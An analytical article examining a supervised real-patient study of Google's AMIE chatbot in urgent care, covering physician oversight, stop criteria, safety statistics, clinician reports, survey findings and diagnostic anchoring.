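Seven physicians from the hospital shared the work. All were board-certified in internal medicine, meaning that they had completed specialist training and passed a national examination. Their training for the study covered the four criteria for stopping a chat and the accompanying safety plans. Brodeur and colleagues don't describe these plans, which would have been important in an emergency because a doctor on a video call can't walk into the next room to help and first has to find out where the patient is.

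The MedPath registration describes the supervisor as "an independent physician". The supervisor was independent of the patient's care and was never the clinician who saw the patient afterwards. Hits Radio reports that doctors monitored the conversations "and were also sent the chat transcript", which makes it sound as if the same doctors did both. Separating the roles also let the researchers study whether a transcript and summary help a clinician who hadn't watched the chat.

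The supervisors were less independent of the study itself. Some of them were also among the eight clinical evaluators, all of whom are co-authors. The researchers made sure no evaluator rated a chat he or she had supervised. Shared authorship probably made little difference to safety, because a physician who sees a patient in trouble has strong reasons to step in, whoever is paying for the research. It is more of a concern for the opinions of AMIE that supervisors gave in interviews after the study.

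Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare the oversight of AMIE with a senior doctor's supervision of clinicians in training. Residents at the Boston practice work under similar supervision and must settle the final plan for an urgent care visit with an attending physician. AMIE was supervised more closely in one respect, because a physician read every line of the conversation, while an attending often hears only the resident's summary. But an attending can also examine the patient. AMIE's supervising physician had only the chat, the call and perhaps the patient's medical record. Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether supervisors read the record beforehand. If a patient forgot to mention a blood thinner, only a physician who had seen the record would have known about the omission.

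### The four reasons to stop a chat

Any one of the four preset criteria was enough to end a chat. According to MedPath, the number of terminations was a primary outcome, and the researchers planned to count them by criterion and describe the errors involved.

An *immediate concern for harm to self or others* would arise if a patient typed, for example, that they planned to kill themselves that night or to attack a relative. A patient who writes "I can't go on like this" after a month of back pain is harder to interpret, and the physician would have to decide whether this was despair or exasperation. The study excluded mental health visits, but someone who books a visit about back pain can be suicidal too.

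The researchers also told supervisors to stop a chat if the patient showed *significant emotional distress related to the AI interaction*. For example, a patient who has found a lump might see cancer on AMIE's list and panic. The physician has to judge how upset the patient is and whether AMIE is the cause, since a patient in severe pain may already be crying when the chat starts. Distress is easy to miss in typed messages. Seeing the patient's face would help, but Brodeur and colleagues say only that the physician's camera was off, not whether the patient's was on.

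The broadest criterion was *potential for clinical harm*, which the supervisor judged from the conversation. It would cover dangerous advice from AMIE, and presumably also an emergency that AMIE failed to recognize. The invented patient takes lisinopril, which occasionally causes dangerous swelling of the lips and tongue. If she typed that her tongue felt thick and AMIE kept asking about heartburn, any physician would stop the chat. Milder cases are less clear, because the criterion sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be. Suppose AMIE tells a patient that a rash is probably harmless, and the supervisor would like someone to look at it the same day. There is some potential for harm, but the supervisor might reasonably wait a few minutes and raise the matter in the debrief.

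A *patient's explicit request to end the session* was the criterion that needed the least judgement, and the patient didn't have to give a reason. Because the request had to be explicit, the criterion didn't cover a patient who disliked the chat and gave shorter and shorter answers to get it over with. It also didn't apply when a patient finished the chat normally, or to the two chats that ended because of the study's entry rules.

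Brodeur and colleagues say they deliberately left the criteria flexible so that many different situations could qualify. This is a reasonable choice for a first study with real patients, because it lets the physician act on anything that looks wrong. A strict checklist, with items such as "stop if the patient reports chest pain with breathlessness", would be easier to apply consistently but would miss problems that nobody had thought of.

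The disadvantage is that the seven physicians may have had slightly different thresholds for stopping a chat. Only one of them watched each chat, and the researchers report no test of whether the supervisors would have agreed. They could have tested this fairly easily by having all seven read the same ten transcripts and mark any places where they would have stopped the chat.

### The first ten patients

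The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, who had appointments with five of the practice's attending physicians. Residents and nurse practitioners saw study patients only later. Brodeur and colleagues don't explain this order, but it meant that the practice's senior doctors received AMIE's output first.

The researchers had planned from the start to pause recruitment for a safety check after the tenth patient. Study staff at the hospital reviewed all the data, including the chat transcripts, to make sure the supervision was working before anyone else could join. A reviewer can read a transcript slowly and look for moments when the supervising physician should have stepped in but didn't. The staff made no changes to the protocol after the review.

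A pilot of ten chats can expose faults in the routine, such as a screen-sharing arrangement that keeps failing or a survey that supervisors misunderstand, but it is too small to reliably find uncommon medical errors. If AMIE made a particular dangerous mistake in one chat out of ten, there would be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the first ten patients would encounter it. For a mistake that occurs in one chat out of a hundred, that chance would be about 90%. The pilot was therefore better evidence that the procedure worked than that AMIE was safe, and the researchers kept a physician on every later call.

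The reviewers came from the hospital that ran the study. Large drug trials often give this task to an outside committee that can recommend stopping the trial. An internal review seems proportionate for a small study with a doctor present at every chat, although outsiders might have been quicker to question the supervisors' decisions.

### The cost in physician time

Getting started caused the most trouble. In interviews, supervising physicians described problems with the study logins and with computer permissions for screen sharing and microphone use. Some patients needed live guidance to get through these steps. Most of these problems came from the supervision and the research set-up. A patient using AMIE unsupervised would not have to share a screen, and a clinic could put the chat behind its existing patient portal login.

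Once patients were connected, they quickly got used to the chat, and the physicians had little to do except watch. But one physician had to stay for the whole of each session, including the long ones with older patients. When AMIE became slow to respond, before the change of model, the physician had to wait with the patient.

Brodeur and colleagues do not report how long the chats took, so the total physician time depends on the assumed session length. The table shows the physician hours for three possible lengths, each covering set-up, chat and debrief. The last column gives the same calculation for all 1,452 urgent care visits that the practice scheduled during the study.

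| Assumed length of a session | Hours for 100 completed chats | Hours for all 1,452 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 | 726 |
| 45 minutes | 75 | 1,089 |
| 60 minutes | 100 | 1,452 |

The true figure for the study would be somewhat higher, because supervising physicians also spent time on chats that patients did not complete and may have waited for patients who never turned up.

This is a manageable amount of time for a research project. The study lasted about 35 weeks, so 75 hours is roughly two hours a week, shared among seven people. If the practice had offered a supervised chat before every urgent care visit, 45-minute sessions would have taken about 31 hours of physician time a week, which is most of a full-time job. Even if AMIE's summary saved the treating clinician ten minutes of a 20-minute appointment, the practice would lose time overall because each chat would need 45 minutes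 of supervision.

Live supervision on this scale therefore makes sense as a precaution in research but not as a way to run a clinic. The researchers seem to agree. Brodeur and colleagues call it "resource intensive", and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe it as one possible approach, alongside having a physician review the conversation afterwards.

Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that live supervision can serve as a "gold standard" for overseeing what a language model tells patients. It is stricter than a later review because the physician can act while the patient is still there. But the study did not measure how many errors a supervising physician notices. Attention can slip over half an hour, especially since watching conversations that nearly always go well is monotonous. The clinical evaluators' later ratings of the transcripts are a partial check, since they might reveal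 errors that a supervisor missed. A direct test would be to plant mistakes in simulated chats and count how many the supervisors catch.

### What the supervisors thought of AMIE

After the study, the research team invited all seven supervising physicians to an interview, and five agreed, although Brodeur and colleagues write in their methods section that the team interviewed all of them. The interviewers asked about safety, the burden of watching patients in real time, and technical obstacles. The team then looked for common themes in the interview notes. The published summary doesn't show how many of the five held each view.

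The physicians' overall opinion of AMIE was favourable. They found it thorough, said that its reading of a case usually matched their own, and thought it could save time on history taking before a visit. In Brodeur and colleagues' summary, they saw AMIE as a promising "resident-level" tool that works best with clear supervision. Only a few physicians gave these opinions, and some may also have been co-authors, but they had watched AMIE's full conversations with real patients, which very few other doctors had done.

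The supervisors worried mostly about what might happen in wider use. One concern was *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Unlike AMIE in this study, a chatbot available to patients at any hour would be used in emergencies. It would have to recognize, for example, that a patient's "indigestion" might be a heart attack.

They also feared that AMIE might validate health anxiety too readily. For example, if a patient with tension headaches is convinced they have a brain tumour, a sympathetic chatbot that discusses the fear at length and then lists a tumour as a possibility may leave them more frightened than before. The stop criterion for emotional distress would help only if the patient became visibly upset during the chat, and this patient might not become upset until that night. A physician could put the fear in perspective during the debrief, but an unsupervised chatbot would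 have to do this itself.

A related concern was that AMIE listed many possible diagnoses in complicated cases. A longer list is less likely to leave out the right one, but it gives patients more to worry about and clinicians more to rule out.

Finally, the supervisors warned against overreliance on AMIE by patients or clinicians, and against *anchoring*, the tendency to stick with the first explanation one hears. If AMIE lists acid reflux first for a patient with chest discomfort, the treating clinician may ask fewer questions about the heart. A supervising physician could correct AMIE's list during the debrief, but could not see how the clinician used it at the appointment several days later.

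## What the supervisors recorded and what zero safety stops shows

No supervising physician stopped a chat on safety grounds. Brodeur and colleagues report that none of the four criteria was met during the study. According to Live Well News, the peer-reviewed version has the same result.

The supervisors sometimes stepped in without ending the chat. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, writes that AMIE operated "without a single safety intervention", which is true only if "intervention" means stopping the chat. A few lines later, Yesil mentions made-up statements and additions that supervisors had reported.

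### What the supervisors corrected or added

The preprint describes three occasions when a physician commented to the patient during the chat or at the end of it.

In one case, the physician asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Brodeur and colleagues don't name the condition. For the invented patient with the three-week cough, a supervisor might have asked about sudden chest pain, coughing up blood or a swollen calf, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung.

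Another physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Doctors often end a consultation with this advice, and it is especially useful when the appointment is several days away. It is unclear whether AMIE had left the advice out or stated it vaguely.

The remaining comment corrected AMIE for telling a patient that an operation was in the future when it had already taken place. One possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge ended in January 2025, and the study began in April. A language model that isn't given today's date may respond as if little time has passed since its training, and so describe an operation in March 2025 as upcoming. Such an error can matter medically. For example, a fever a week after an operation may mean an infected wound, which AMIE could overlook if it placed the operation in the future.

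The emergency check matters most of the three for judging safety. Brodeur and colleagues write in their discussion that the chats raised no concern about potential clinical harm. That is slightly too strong, because a physician who asks extra questions to rule out an emergency is concerned about potential harm, at least until the patient answers.

#### Three chats or six?

The *Lancet* version seems to have a higher count. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Yesil mentions "minor hallucinations" and "frequent needed addendums" but gives no numbers. Six chats out of about 100 is not very frequent, so the Live Well News figures are more useful.

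The two versions may not contradict each other. The wrongly dated operation could be the made-up statement, and the other two comments in the preprint were additions. "As many as six" also suggests a maximum. If the researchers counted corrections and additions separately, one chat could appear in both counts, and fewer than six chats would be affected. The journal version may instead include comments that supervisors wrote down but never made to the patient, while the preprint may count only remarks to patients.

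Either way, supervisors corrected or added to roughly 3% to 6% of chats. At that rate, if patients had chatted with AMIE before each of the practice's 1,452 urgent care visits, supervisors would have corrected or added to between 44 and 87 chats. Without a supervisor, those patients would have had to wait until their appointment to hear the corrections or additions.

The true number of errors may be higher, since the supervisors' survey asked about interruptions, not every small mistake. The clinical evaluators' later ratings of how accurately AMIE explained medical information are not much help in estimating it. None of the 98 analysed chats received a poor or even a middling score, although one almost certainly contained the wrong date for the operation. Each score was the median of three evaluators' ratings, so a single evaluator's objection would not have shown up in the result.

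#### Why a correction was not a stop

A safety stop ended the chat, while a correction was made during the chat or afterwards, so the number of safety stops depends partly on what the physician chose to do. The supervisor who checked for an emergency could have ended the chat first and asked the questions afterwards. The count would then have been one instead of zero, even though AMIE's messages and the patient's condition were the same.

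Physicians would talk to the patient in the debrief minutes later, so they had little reason to interrupt over a wrong date or a missing piece of advice. Waiting was sensible, since an interruption can confuse or alarm a patient, but it means the number of stops measures only the problems that a physician thought could not wait.

### Which chats the zero covers

Live Well News links the absence of safety stops to 98 patients in its headline, while Brodeur and colleagues refer to "all 100 patient-AMIE conversations". Neither number is quite right, because a chat that a physician stopped could not be among the 100 completed chats or the 98 that the researchers analysed. Any safety stop would have to be among the 14 chats that patients started but did not finish.

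Brodeur and colleagues attribute all 14 unfinished chats to technical faults, departures from the protocol or the two excluded complaints. By this classification, none of the 114 chats that patients started was stopped for safety. This is slightly uncertain because they don't say what the departures from the protocol were. The unfinished chats also add little evidence of safety, as some may have failed within minutes, so the 100 completed chats are a better basis for the statistics below.

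#### The two excluded complaints

The researchers classified the chats about pregnancy and mental health as cases that met the study's exclusion criteria, not as safety stops. This is reasonable because a patient who wants to discuss a pregnancy or a low mood is not necessarily in danger.

But both chats count toward how often a patient raised something that AMIE was not ready to handle, which gives two out of 114, or 1.8%. Brodeur and colleagues do not report whether AMIE or the supervising physician noticed the problem, which matters because an unsupervised chatbot would have to notice it alone.

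### How rare a problem could the study have missed?

A study can find no problems because there are none or because it was too small to find them. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all chats would lead to a safety stop. The chance that one chat goes by without a stop is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* chats all do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often use the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper limit:

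(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 chats, the limit is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one stop in 100 chats would have been more than 95%. Dividing 3 by the number of chats, a shortcut known as the "rule of three", gives almost the same answer, 3%.

The table gives the limit for different numbers of chats. The last column gives the chance that a problem that affects one in 1,000 chats would appear at least once.

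| Chats with no safety stop | 95% upper limit | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the pilot) | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 50 (about half the study, or one Gemini model) | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 (completed chats) | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 114 (started chats) | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 3,000 (a hypothetical larger study) | 0.1% | 95.0% |

The 3% limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the real rate of safety stops could be far lower. But the study can't rule out a rate just under 3%, which would mean about 43 safety stops if every urgent care visit during the study had included a chat.

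Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients enough to measure safety and feasibility, which is fair for common problems. If AMIE had seriously upset one patient in ten, the chance of seeing no such case in 100 chats would be less than one in 30,000. But the sample is much too small to detect rare problems, which can be the most serious in medicine. A dangerous mistake that AMIE makes once in 1,000 chats would have had a 90% chance of not appearing in the study. The preprint gives confidence intervals for AMIE's diagnostic accuracy but not for its safety result, so a reader could easily miss this limitation.

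Researchers would need nearly 3,000 chats without a safety stop to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000. At the study's pace of 100 completed chats in about 35 weeks, that would take 20 years. It would still take well over a year if every urgent care patient at the practice took part.

The calculation also assumes that supervisors stop every chat that should be stopped. If they catch only half, the upper limit for 100 chats doubles to about 6%. The limit applies only to patients and conditions like those in the study, so a larger sample of the same kind would not make the result more relevant to unsupervised use.

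### Testing the claim that AMIE was safe

Google Research describes supervised use of AMIE for this task as "conversationally safe". Brodeur and colleagues use the same phrase in their conclusion, where they also mention the live oversight, but elsewhere in the preprint they make the broader claim that conversational AI "can be safe in patients presenting with most urgent care complaints". The study supports the narrower claim better, because the conditions that protected its patients also made a safety stop less likely.

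#### Patients knew that a doctor was watching

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them, a tendency called the Hawthorne effect. Brodeur and colleagues accept that it may explain some of AMIE's good performance and may have inflated the ratings in surveys and interviews.

It may also have affected the number of stops more directly, because two of the four criteria depended on patients showing distress or asking to leave. A patient who is being paid and knows that a doctor has set aside time for the call may sit through an irritating chat out of politeness. A worrying diagnosis is probably also less frightening when a doctor is about to return to the call to explain it. The same patient might close the window or panic if they were alone at home.

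Observation could also have made AMIE's job harder if patients left out embarrassing symptoms. The overall effect on AMIE's performance is therefore uncertain, but observation probably reduced the number of stops.

Researchers could measure the effect by having physicians review some chats shortly afterwards instead of live. Brodeur and colleagues describe such a system, Alan Health's chatbot Mo, in which a physician had to rate every reply within 15 minutes. They note that studies of Mo and of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, also found that physicians or staff seldom had to intervene for safety reasons. This is mildly reassuring, but the systems did different jobs. The researchers stress that AMIE went further than Mo by ending its conversations with possible diagnoses.

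#### The debrief could repair errors

A physician spoke to every patient who completed a chat, so a mistake by AMIE had little time to do harm. The patient who needed clearer advice about emergency care got it within minutes. The study doesn't show what that patient would have done without it.

The same problem affects any evidence from after the chat. Two patients missed their appointments and came to no harm, but both had already been through a debrief. The treating clinicians' survey also reflects the combined effect of AMIE, a supervising physician and a clinic visit. Of the 44 responses from clinicians who had been able to look at AMIE's material, 30 rated preparing with it as harmless or somewhat harmless, 13 were neutral, and one rated it "somewhat harmful". The preprint doesn't explain that rating.

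Brodeur and colleagues are open about this. They call their approach "rigorous and conservative" and present the results as a reason for larger trials in which people remain closely involved. For a first study with real patients, it was right to put protection ahead of a cleaner measurement. To estimate the risk without exposing patients to it, a later study could have supervisors write down, before each debrief, what they intend to correct and how much harm the error might cause if nobody mentioned it.

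#### Nobody tested AMIE on a real emergency

Brodeur and colleagues state that AMIE's ability to handle a real-world emergency "remains unstudied" because clinic staff had screened emergencies out. They say AMIE is designed to advise immediate action, such as a visit to an emergency department, when necessary. That design is not evidence that AMIE gives this advice reliably.

*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, gives an example of this difficulty. Two volunteers described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised getting medical help at once. The other worded it differently and got a different response.

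AMIE might do better, because it asks follow-up questions and could find out how suddenly the headache began. GPT-4o is also a different, older system. But the example shows why a good record with coughs and sore backs is weak evidence of how AMIE would handle emergencies, where one missing word can matter a great deal. In the only Boston chat known to have raised a possible emergency, the supervising physician asked the questions that ruled it out.

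Even without the screening, 100 chats would probably have been too few to reveal a missed emergency. Suppose one patient in 100 had an emergency and AMIE missed one emergency in ten. A missed emergency would then occur once in 1,000 chats on average, and the study would have had about a 10% chance of including one. Tests with patient actors are a better place to start, because researchers can present hundreds of emergencies in many wordings without putting anyone at risk.

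## The report sent to the treating clinician

Before each appointment, the research team sent the treating clinician a document containing the full transcript of the patient's chat and a summary that AMIE wrote afterward. A clinician in a hurry could read the summary and turn to the transcript for details.

### What the report contained

For the invented patient with the cough, the summary might have resembled a short referral letter covering the cough, her new blood pressure tablet (lisinopril), the recent cold and the wheeze. The transcript would add her exact words and the possible causes AMIE gave her. The clinician therefore saw the same list of diagnoses as the patient, which is useful at the appointment because a patient who suddenly asks about asthma may have got the idea from AMIE.

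The report left out AMIE's management plan, although the transcript still included any next steps a patient had asked about, such as a chest X-ray. The report also left out AMIE's reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that the reasoning would have helped clinicians diagnose better, since AMIE's confidence rose during chats whether or not it was moving toward the correct diagnosis. Showing clinicians this rising confidence might even have made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

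Patients could correct AMIE's account of their symptoms during the chat, but AMIE wrote the clinician's summary afterwards, and the preprint describes no step in which the patient or the supervising physician approved it. A clinician who read only the summary would have missed any mistake AMIE introduced while writing it.

Corrections from the debrief may not have reached the clinician either. According to Hits Radio, the journal version reports one chat in which AMIE made something up and five in which someone, presumably the supervising physician, added clinical information. If nobody passed these remarks on, up to six reports lacked something the patient had already heard. The clinician could probably spot a wrong operation date in the patient's record, but would have no way of knowing that a colleague had given the patient extra advice about when to go to hospital. A box at the top of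 the report for the supervisor's comments would have easily solved this.

### Delivery by email

The hospital saved each transcript on its own secure systems, and research staff then emailed the report to the clinician. AMIE had no connection to the electronic health record, so the report didn't appear automatically beside the test results and earlier notes that clinicians read before a visit. Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether anyone later added a copy to the record. If nobody did, a colleague who saw the patient later would have learned about the chat only from the patient or the treating clinician's notes.

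Patients could chat with AMIE up to five days before the appointment or on the same day, so there was sometimes little time for the manual steps. If a patient finished a chat at ten in the morning and had an appointment at two, staff had four hours to store the transcript and send the email, and the clinician had to open it between other patients.

Brodeur and colleagues say clinicians couldn't read some reports before the visit because of this lead time. The survey asked clinicians who hadn't seen the report why not, but the preprint doesn't give their answers, so we can't tell how many emails arrived too late and how many went unread.

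Reports that arrived in time could still be inconvenient. Some clinicians complained that they came outside the hours normally set aside to prepare for clinic, so they had to review the same patient more than once. For example, a doctor might read the records of Tuesday's patients on Monday evening, then get an email about one of them on Tuesday morning and have to open that record again. Any time AMIE saved during the appointment has to be weighed against this extra work.

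The researchers expect a closer connection to the clinic's systems to make delivery faster and more automatic. That should fix most of the delays, but clinicians would see the report in time only if it appeared where they already prepare for visits and if patients finished their chats before that preparation began.

### Who received it

The 100 patients who completed a chat had appointments with three kinds of clinician, and the arrangements for checking the clinician's plan differed.

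| Treating clinician | Patients scheduled | Who received the report | Who else oversaw the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physician | 62 | The attending | Nobody |
| Resident | 26 | The resident | An attending, who was not sent the report |
| Nurse practitioner | 12 | The nurse practitioner | Nobody directly |

These are scheduled appointments, so the table includes the two patients who never attended.

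The research team did not send the report to the residents' attendings because residents at this clinic may discuss their patients with any of several attendings, and staff could not predict which one would be involved. The attending would therefore learn about AMIE's list only if the resident or the patient mentioned it.

An attending who hadn't seen AMIE's list could think about the case afresh. But the resident might pass on AMIE's idea without saying where it came from. If a resident reports that the patient's cough is probably due to lisinopril, the attending may assume that the resident worked this out from the history and examination. An attending who knew that a chatbot had suggested it might ask a few more questions. Residents could have forwarded the email to the attending on the day, or mentioned AMIE when presenting the case.

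### The visit as a second check

The appointment provided a second check on AMIE, after the supervising physician. The treating clinician could examine the patient and read the health record, which AMIE could not do. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the UK professional body for family doctors, told Hits Radio that general practitioners also bring "knowledge built up over time" through continuity of care. Only some of the Boston visits had that continuity, because not every patient saw their regular clinician.

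A clinician who never opened the emailed report could still diagnose the patient correctly in the usual way, so ordinary care didn't depend on it. But that clinician was less able to correct what AMIE had told the patient. Suppose the woman with the cough read that she might have asthma and borrowed her sister's inhaler. A clinician who had read the report might ask whether she had tried any asthma treatment, while one who hadn't would depend on her to mention it.

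Reading the report has its own drawback, since a clinician who has seen AMIE's list is no longer a fully independent check on it.

### How often clinicians read the report

Brodeur and colleagues write that, among cases with a completed survey, clinicians could review the material before the visit "only 73% of the time." Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary. The remaining 44 visits are 73% of those surveyed but only 45% of all visits.

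We don't know whether clinicians read the report before the other 38 visits. The total could range from 44 visits, if they read it before none of those, to 82 (84%), if they read it before all of them. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and it may well be below 73%, because a clinician who never opened the report had less reason to fill in a survey about it.

The survey asked whether the clinician had had an opportunity to review the information, so a doctor could answer yes after skimming the summary or studying the whole transcript.

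### What they thought of it

The table below shows the main answers for the 44 visits. The last column divides the same counts by all 98 visits, which gives the minimum share for the whole study.

| Clinician's answer | Visits | Share of 44 | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing with AMIE was very or somewhat helpful | 33 | 75% | 34% |
| It was somewhat unhelpful | 4 | 9% | 4% |
| It was somewhat harmful | 1 | 2% | 1% |
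| Clinician trusted the information | 28 | 64% | 29% |
| Clinician did not trust it | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| It probably or definitely changed the clinician's behaviour | 25 | 57% | 26% |
| It probably or definitely did not | 8 | 18% | 8% |

Most of the remaining answers were neutral.

Clinicians found the report helpful eight times as often as they found it unhelpful, which is a good result for a first attempt, particularly with such an awkward delivery system. But each answer describes one visit, so a doctor who saw several study patients could answer several times. The preprint doesn't give the number of clinicians behind the 44 surveys. If a handful of attendings filled in most of them, the results mostly reflect the opinions of those few doctors.

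Clinicians were more reserved about trust than about helpfulness. In 14 visits, the clinician neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I trust the information from the AMIE conversation". That caution seems healthy, since nobody had checked the document, and a clinician can find a history useful while intending to confirm it.

#### The "somewhat harmful" rating

According to Hits Radio's report on the journal version, a doctor gave this rating after AMIE listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious.

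Cancer may have been a reasonable entry on the list, but the patient was worried enough for the treating clinician to notice. A supervising physician had watched the chat and spoken to the patient afterwards, but hadn't stopped the chat for emotional distress, perhaps because the patient seemed calm at the time. The case suggests that the appointment could reveal effects that live supervision missed. Treating clinicians returned no survey for 38 visits, so other patients may have been anxious without the study recording it.

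#### A change in behaviour

The 25 visits in which AMIE probably or definitely changed the clinician's behaviour show that the report had some influence, but not whether it was good. A clinician might have asked about an important symptom that would otherwise have gone unmentioned, or ordered an unnecessary test because the list included a rare condition. The survey invited clinicians to explain their answers, and their comments would help show which happened, but the preprint doesn't include them.

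The survey question covered any behaviour or action during the consultation, so a doctor who only asked questions in a different order could have answered yes. Hits Radio describes the effect more narrowly, writing that the technology may change doctors' "approach to treatment".

### Interviews with ten clinicians

The research team also interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. According to Brodeur and colleagues, these clinicians described a shift from gathering information to verifying it. Instead of starting from nothing, they could confirm the patient's story and spend more of the visit on advice and treatment.

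The treating clinicians compared AMIE's material to the work of a third-year medical student and said its summary was often more detailed than standard intake notes. In the United States, students usually begin full-time work with patients in their third year, and tend to write long, careful histories because they don't yet know what they can safely leave out. The supervising physicians made a more flattering comparison, calling AMIE "resident-level", but they had watched whole conversations, while the treating clinicians mostly judged a document.

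The clinicians also thought patients arrived better organized, with a coherent story and prepared questions. They contrasted this with patients who had searched online and brought scattered facts that didn't apply to them. They felt AMIE's more personal explanation reduced anxiety, though it clearly didn't for the patient who read about cancer. Part of the benefit may also have come from the debrief.

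#### How the choice of clinicians may have affected the findings

Choosing the busiest participants made sense because someone who has read six reports can say more about them than someone who has read one. But most residents had no study patients, so the ten interviewees were probably mostly attendings, perhaps with a few nurse practitioners.

Experienced doctors may be better at spotting a poor suggestion, and they have had years to develop their own way of taking a history. A first-year resident might rely more on AMIE's list, or learn less from a visit in which the chatbot has already asked the questions. The interviews provide little evidence about either possibility.

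Clinicians who saw many study patients had time to get used to the emails and learn which parts of the report to read. A clinician with only one study patient, whose report arrived after the appointment, might have been less enthusiastic. The interviewers belonged to the research team, which may have made the clinicians more polite. The preprint doesn't show how many of the ten clinicians held each opinion. It concludes that they agreed AMIE was "a valuable tool", but in the surveys, clinicians rated the report neutral or somewhat unhelpful for 11 visits.

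#### Did patients notice the difference?

After the appointment, 88 patients completed a survey about whether the clinician seemed well informed, whether they had been spared repeating unnecessary information, and whether the visit felt more efficient than it would have been without AI. The preprint includes the questions but not the answers. Those answers would be a better test of whether clinicians shifted from gathering information to verifying it than the memories of ten clinicians.

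Google's headline for the journal publication suggests that AI could improve the relationship between patients and physicians. The clinicians' survey didn't ask about that relationship. Much of the support for this claim therefore comes from interviews with ten clinicians and 20 patients. Some of the patients can't have said much about it, because the researchers began interviewing patients right after the chat, before they had seen their clinician.

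### Checking the facts or following the list

Verifying a history can be faster than taking one, and it may be more accurate if the clinician has the patient's record open. For the woman with the cough, the clinician could look up when she started lisinopril, listen for a wheeze, and ask about the cold. But these checks only cover facts already in the report, so they would not reveal that a colleague has whooping cough if AMIE never asked about contact with sick people. A clinician who starts with an open question is more likely to hear about it.

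The list of diagnoses makes this problem worse because the clinician may also take it as a cue to stop looking. The supervising physicians warned about this anchoring.

AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases, so a clinician who always accepted it would have been wrong in the other 43. If the 25 visits in which the report changed the clinician's behaviour were typical, AMIE's first suggestion would have been wrong in about 11 of them. In two or three of the 25, the correct diagnosis would not have been on AMIE's list. Many of those clinicians may have used the history and ignored the list, so they did not necessarily make mistakes.

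Anchoring could also have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. In 35 cases, the final diagnosis was the treating clinician's judgement, with no test or specialist to confirm it. If the clinician had adopted AMIE's first suggestion, the later review would probably have counted AMIE as correct. AMIE tended to score higher when no test had confirmed the diagnosis, but those patients may have had simpler problems.

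#### Evidence from a randomized trial

A larger trial suggests that reports like these can shorten consultations. Sorin and Klang describe the trial, which tested PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients at two centres in China before they saw a specialist. Its reports contained a history along with suggested diagnoses and tests. Among the 2,069 participants analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they did not use it. Patients and their companions also found communication easier with PreA, rating it 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without it.

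The specialists considered PreA's reports more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports were easy to improve on because they gave only the patient's age and sex. The time saving is more convincing, since the trial assigned patients at random. It is unclear whether the 76-second saving would carry over to Boston, where a primary care visit normally lasts much longer. Consultations would also be shorter if doctors accepted the chatbot's suggestions too quickly, so time alone can't show whether anchoring occurred.

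In the PreA trial, 56 of the 72 physicians who found the tool useful or very useful named history collection among its most valuable features. If clinicians mainly want the history, a clinic could send that first and show the list of diagnoses only after the clinician has written down a first impression. This would take a few seconds and make the clinician's judgment a more independent check on AMIE.

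The Boston researchers could roughly test for anchoring with data they already have. Their survey asked clinicians for a ranked list of diagnoses after each visit, including the 16 visits where the clinician hadn't read the report beforehand. It would be a warning sign if clinicians who had read the report agreed with AMIE's first suggestion much more often than those who hadn't, especially when AMIE was wrong. The evidence would be weak, because one group has only 16 visits and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later study could randomly assign clinicians to receive either the history alone or the history with AMIE's list of diagnoses, then compare how often each group missed the final diagnosis.

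## How the conversations, diagnoses and plans were judged

Brodeur and colleagues set three *primary outcomes*, the results a study is mainly designed to measure: the number and type of chats that supervising physicians ended, the quality of AMIE's conversations, and the experience of patients and clinicians. The accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses, the quality of its management plans and the interviews were *secondary outcomes*. The researchers chose the number of patients to suit the clinic, not to detect a difference between AMIE and the clinicians. They acknowledge that AMIE and the clinicians are hard to compare in a single-arm study with live supervision.

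The summary in the trial's public registration, which the website Tundra Space reproduces in its Clinical Research Directory, also lists patients' views, clinicians' views, safety, and the quality of the conversations and of AMIE's diagnoses and plans. But it adds that the diagnoses and plans "will not be shared with the patient or physician". In the study, patients and treating clinicians saw AMIE's list of possible diagnoses but not its management plan. The sentence may refer to a separate set of diagnoses for research, but readers would expect the clinicians to reach their own conclusions without AMIE's list. In at least 44 of the 98 visits, the clinician had a chance to read the list first.

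### The final diagnosis

The researchers scored AMIE's diagnosis lists against the diagnosis that a panel of three internists judged most reasonable for each patient. Eight weeks after the visit, the panel read the patient's record, including later test results, scans and specialists' notes. The delay allowed time for slow results to arrive and symptoms to change.

It doesn't remove all doubt. Suppose the clinician replaces the invented patient's lisinopril, and her cough is gone a month later. The panel would probably conclude that lisinopril caused the cough, but a cough left over from a cold could also have cleared up in that time.

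Brodeur and colleagues report that the panel worked without seeing AMIE's output. Judging by the initials in the paper, the panel members appear to have been Adam Rodman, Jacob Koshy and Peter Brodeur. But Rodman also audited the transcripts for identifying details, and those transcripts contained AMIE's lists. It is unclear from the paper whether he audited them before or after reviewing the same patients' records. The panel also read the treating clinicians' notes, which might have mentioned AMIE's suggestions.

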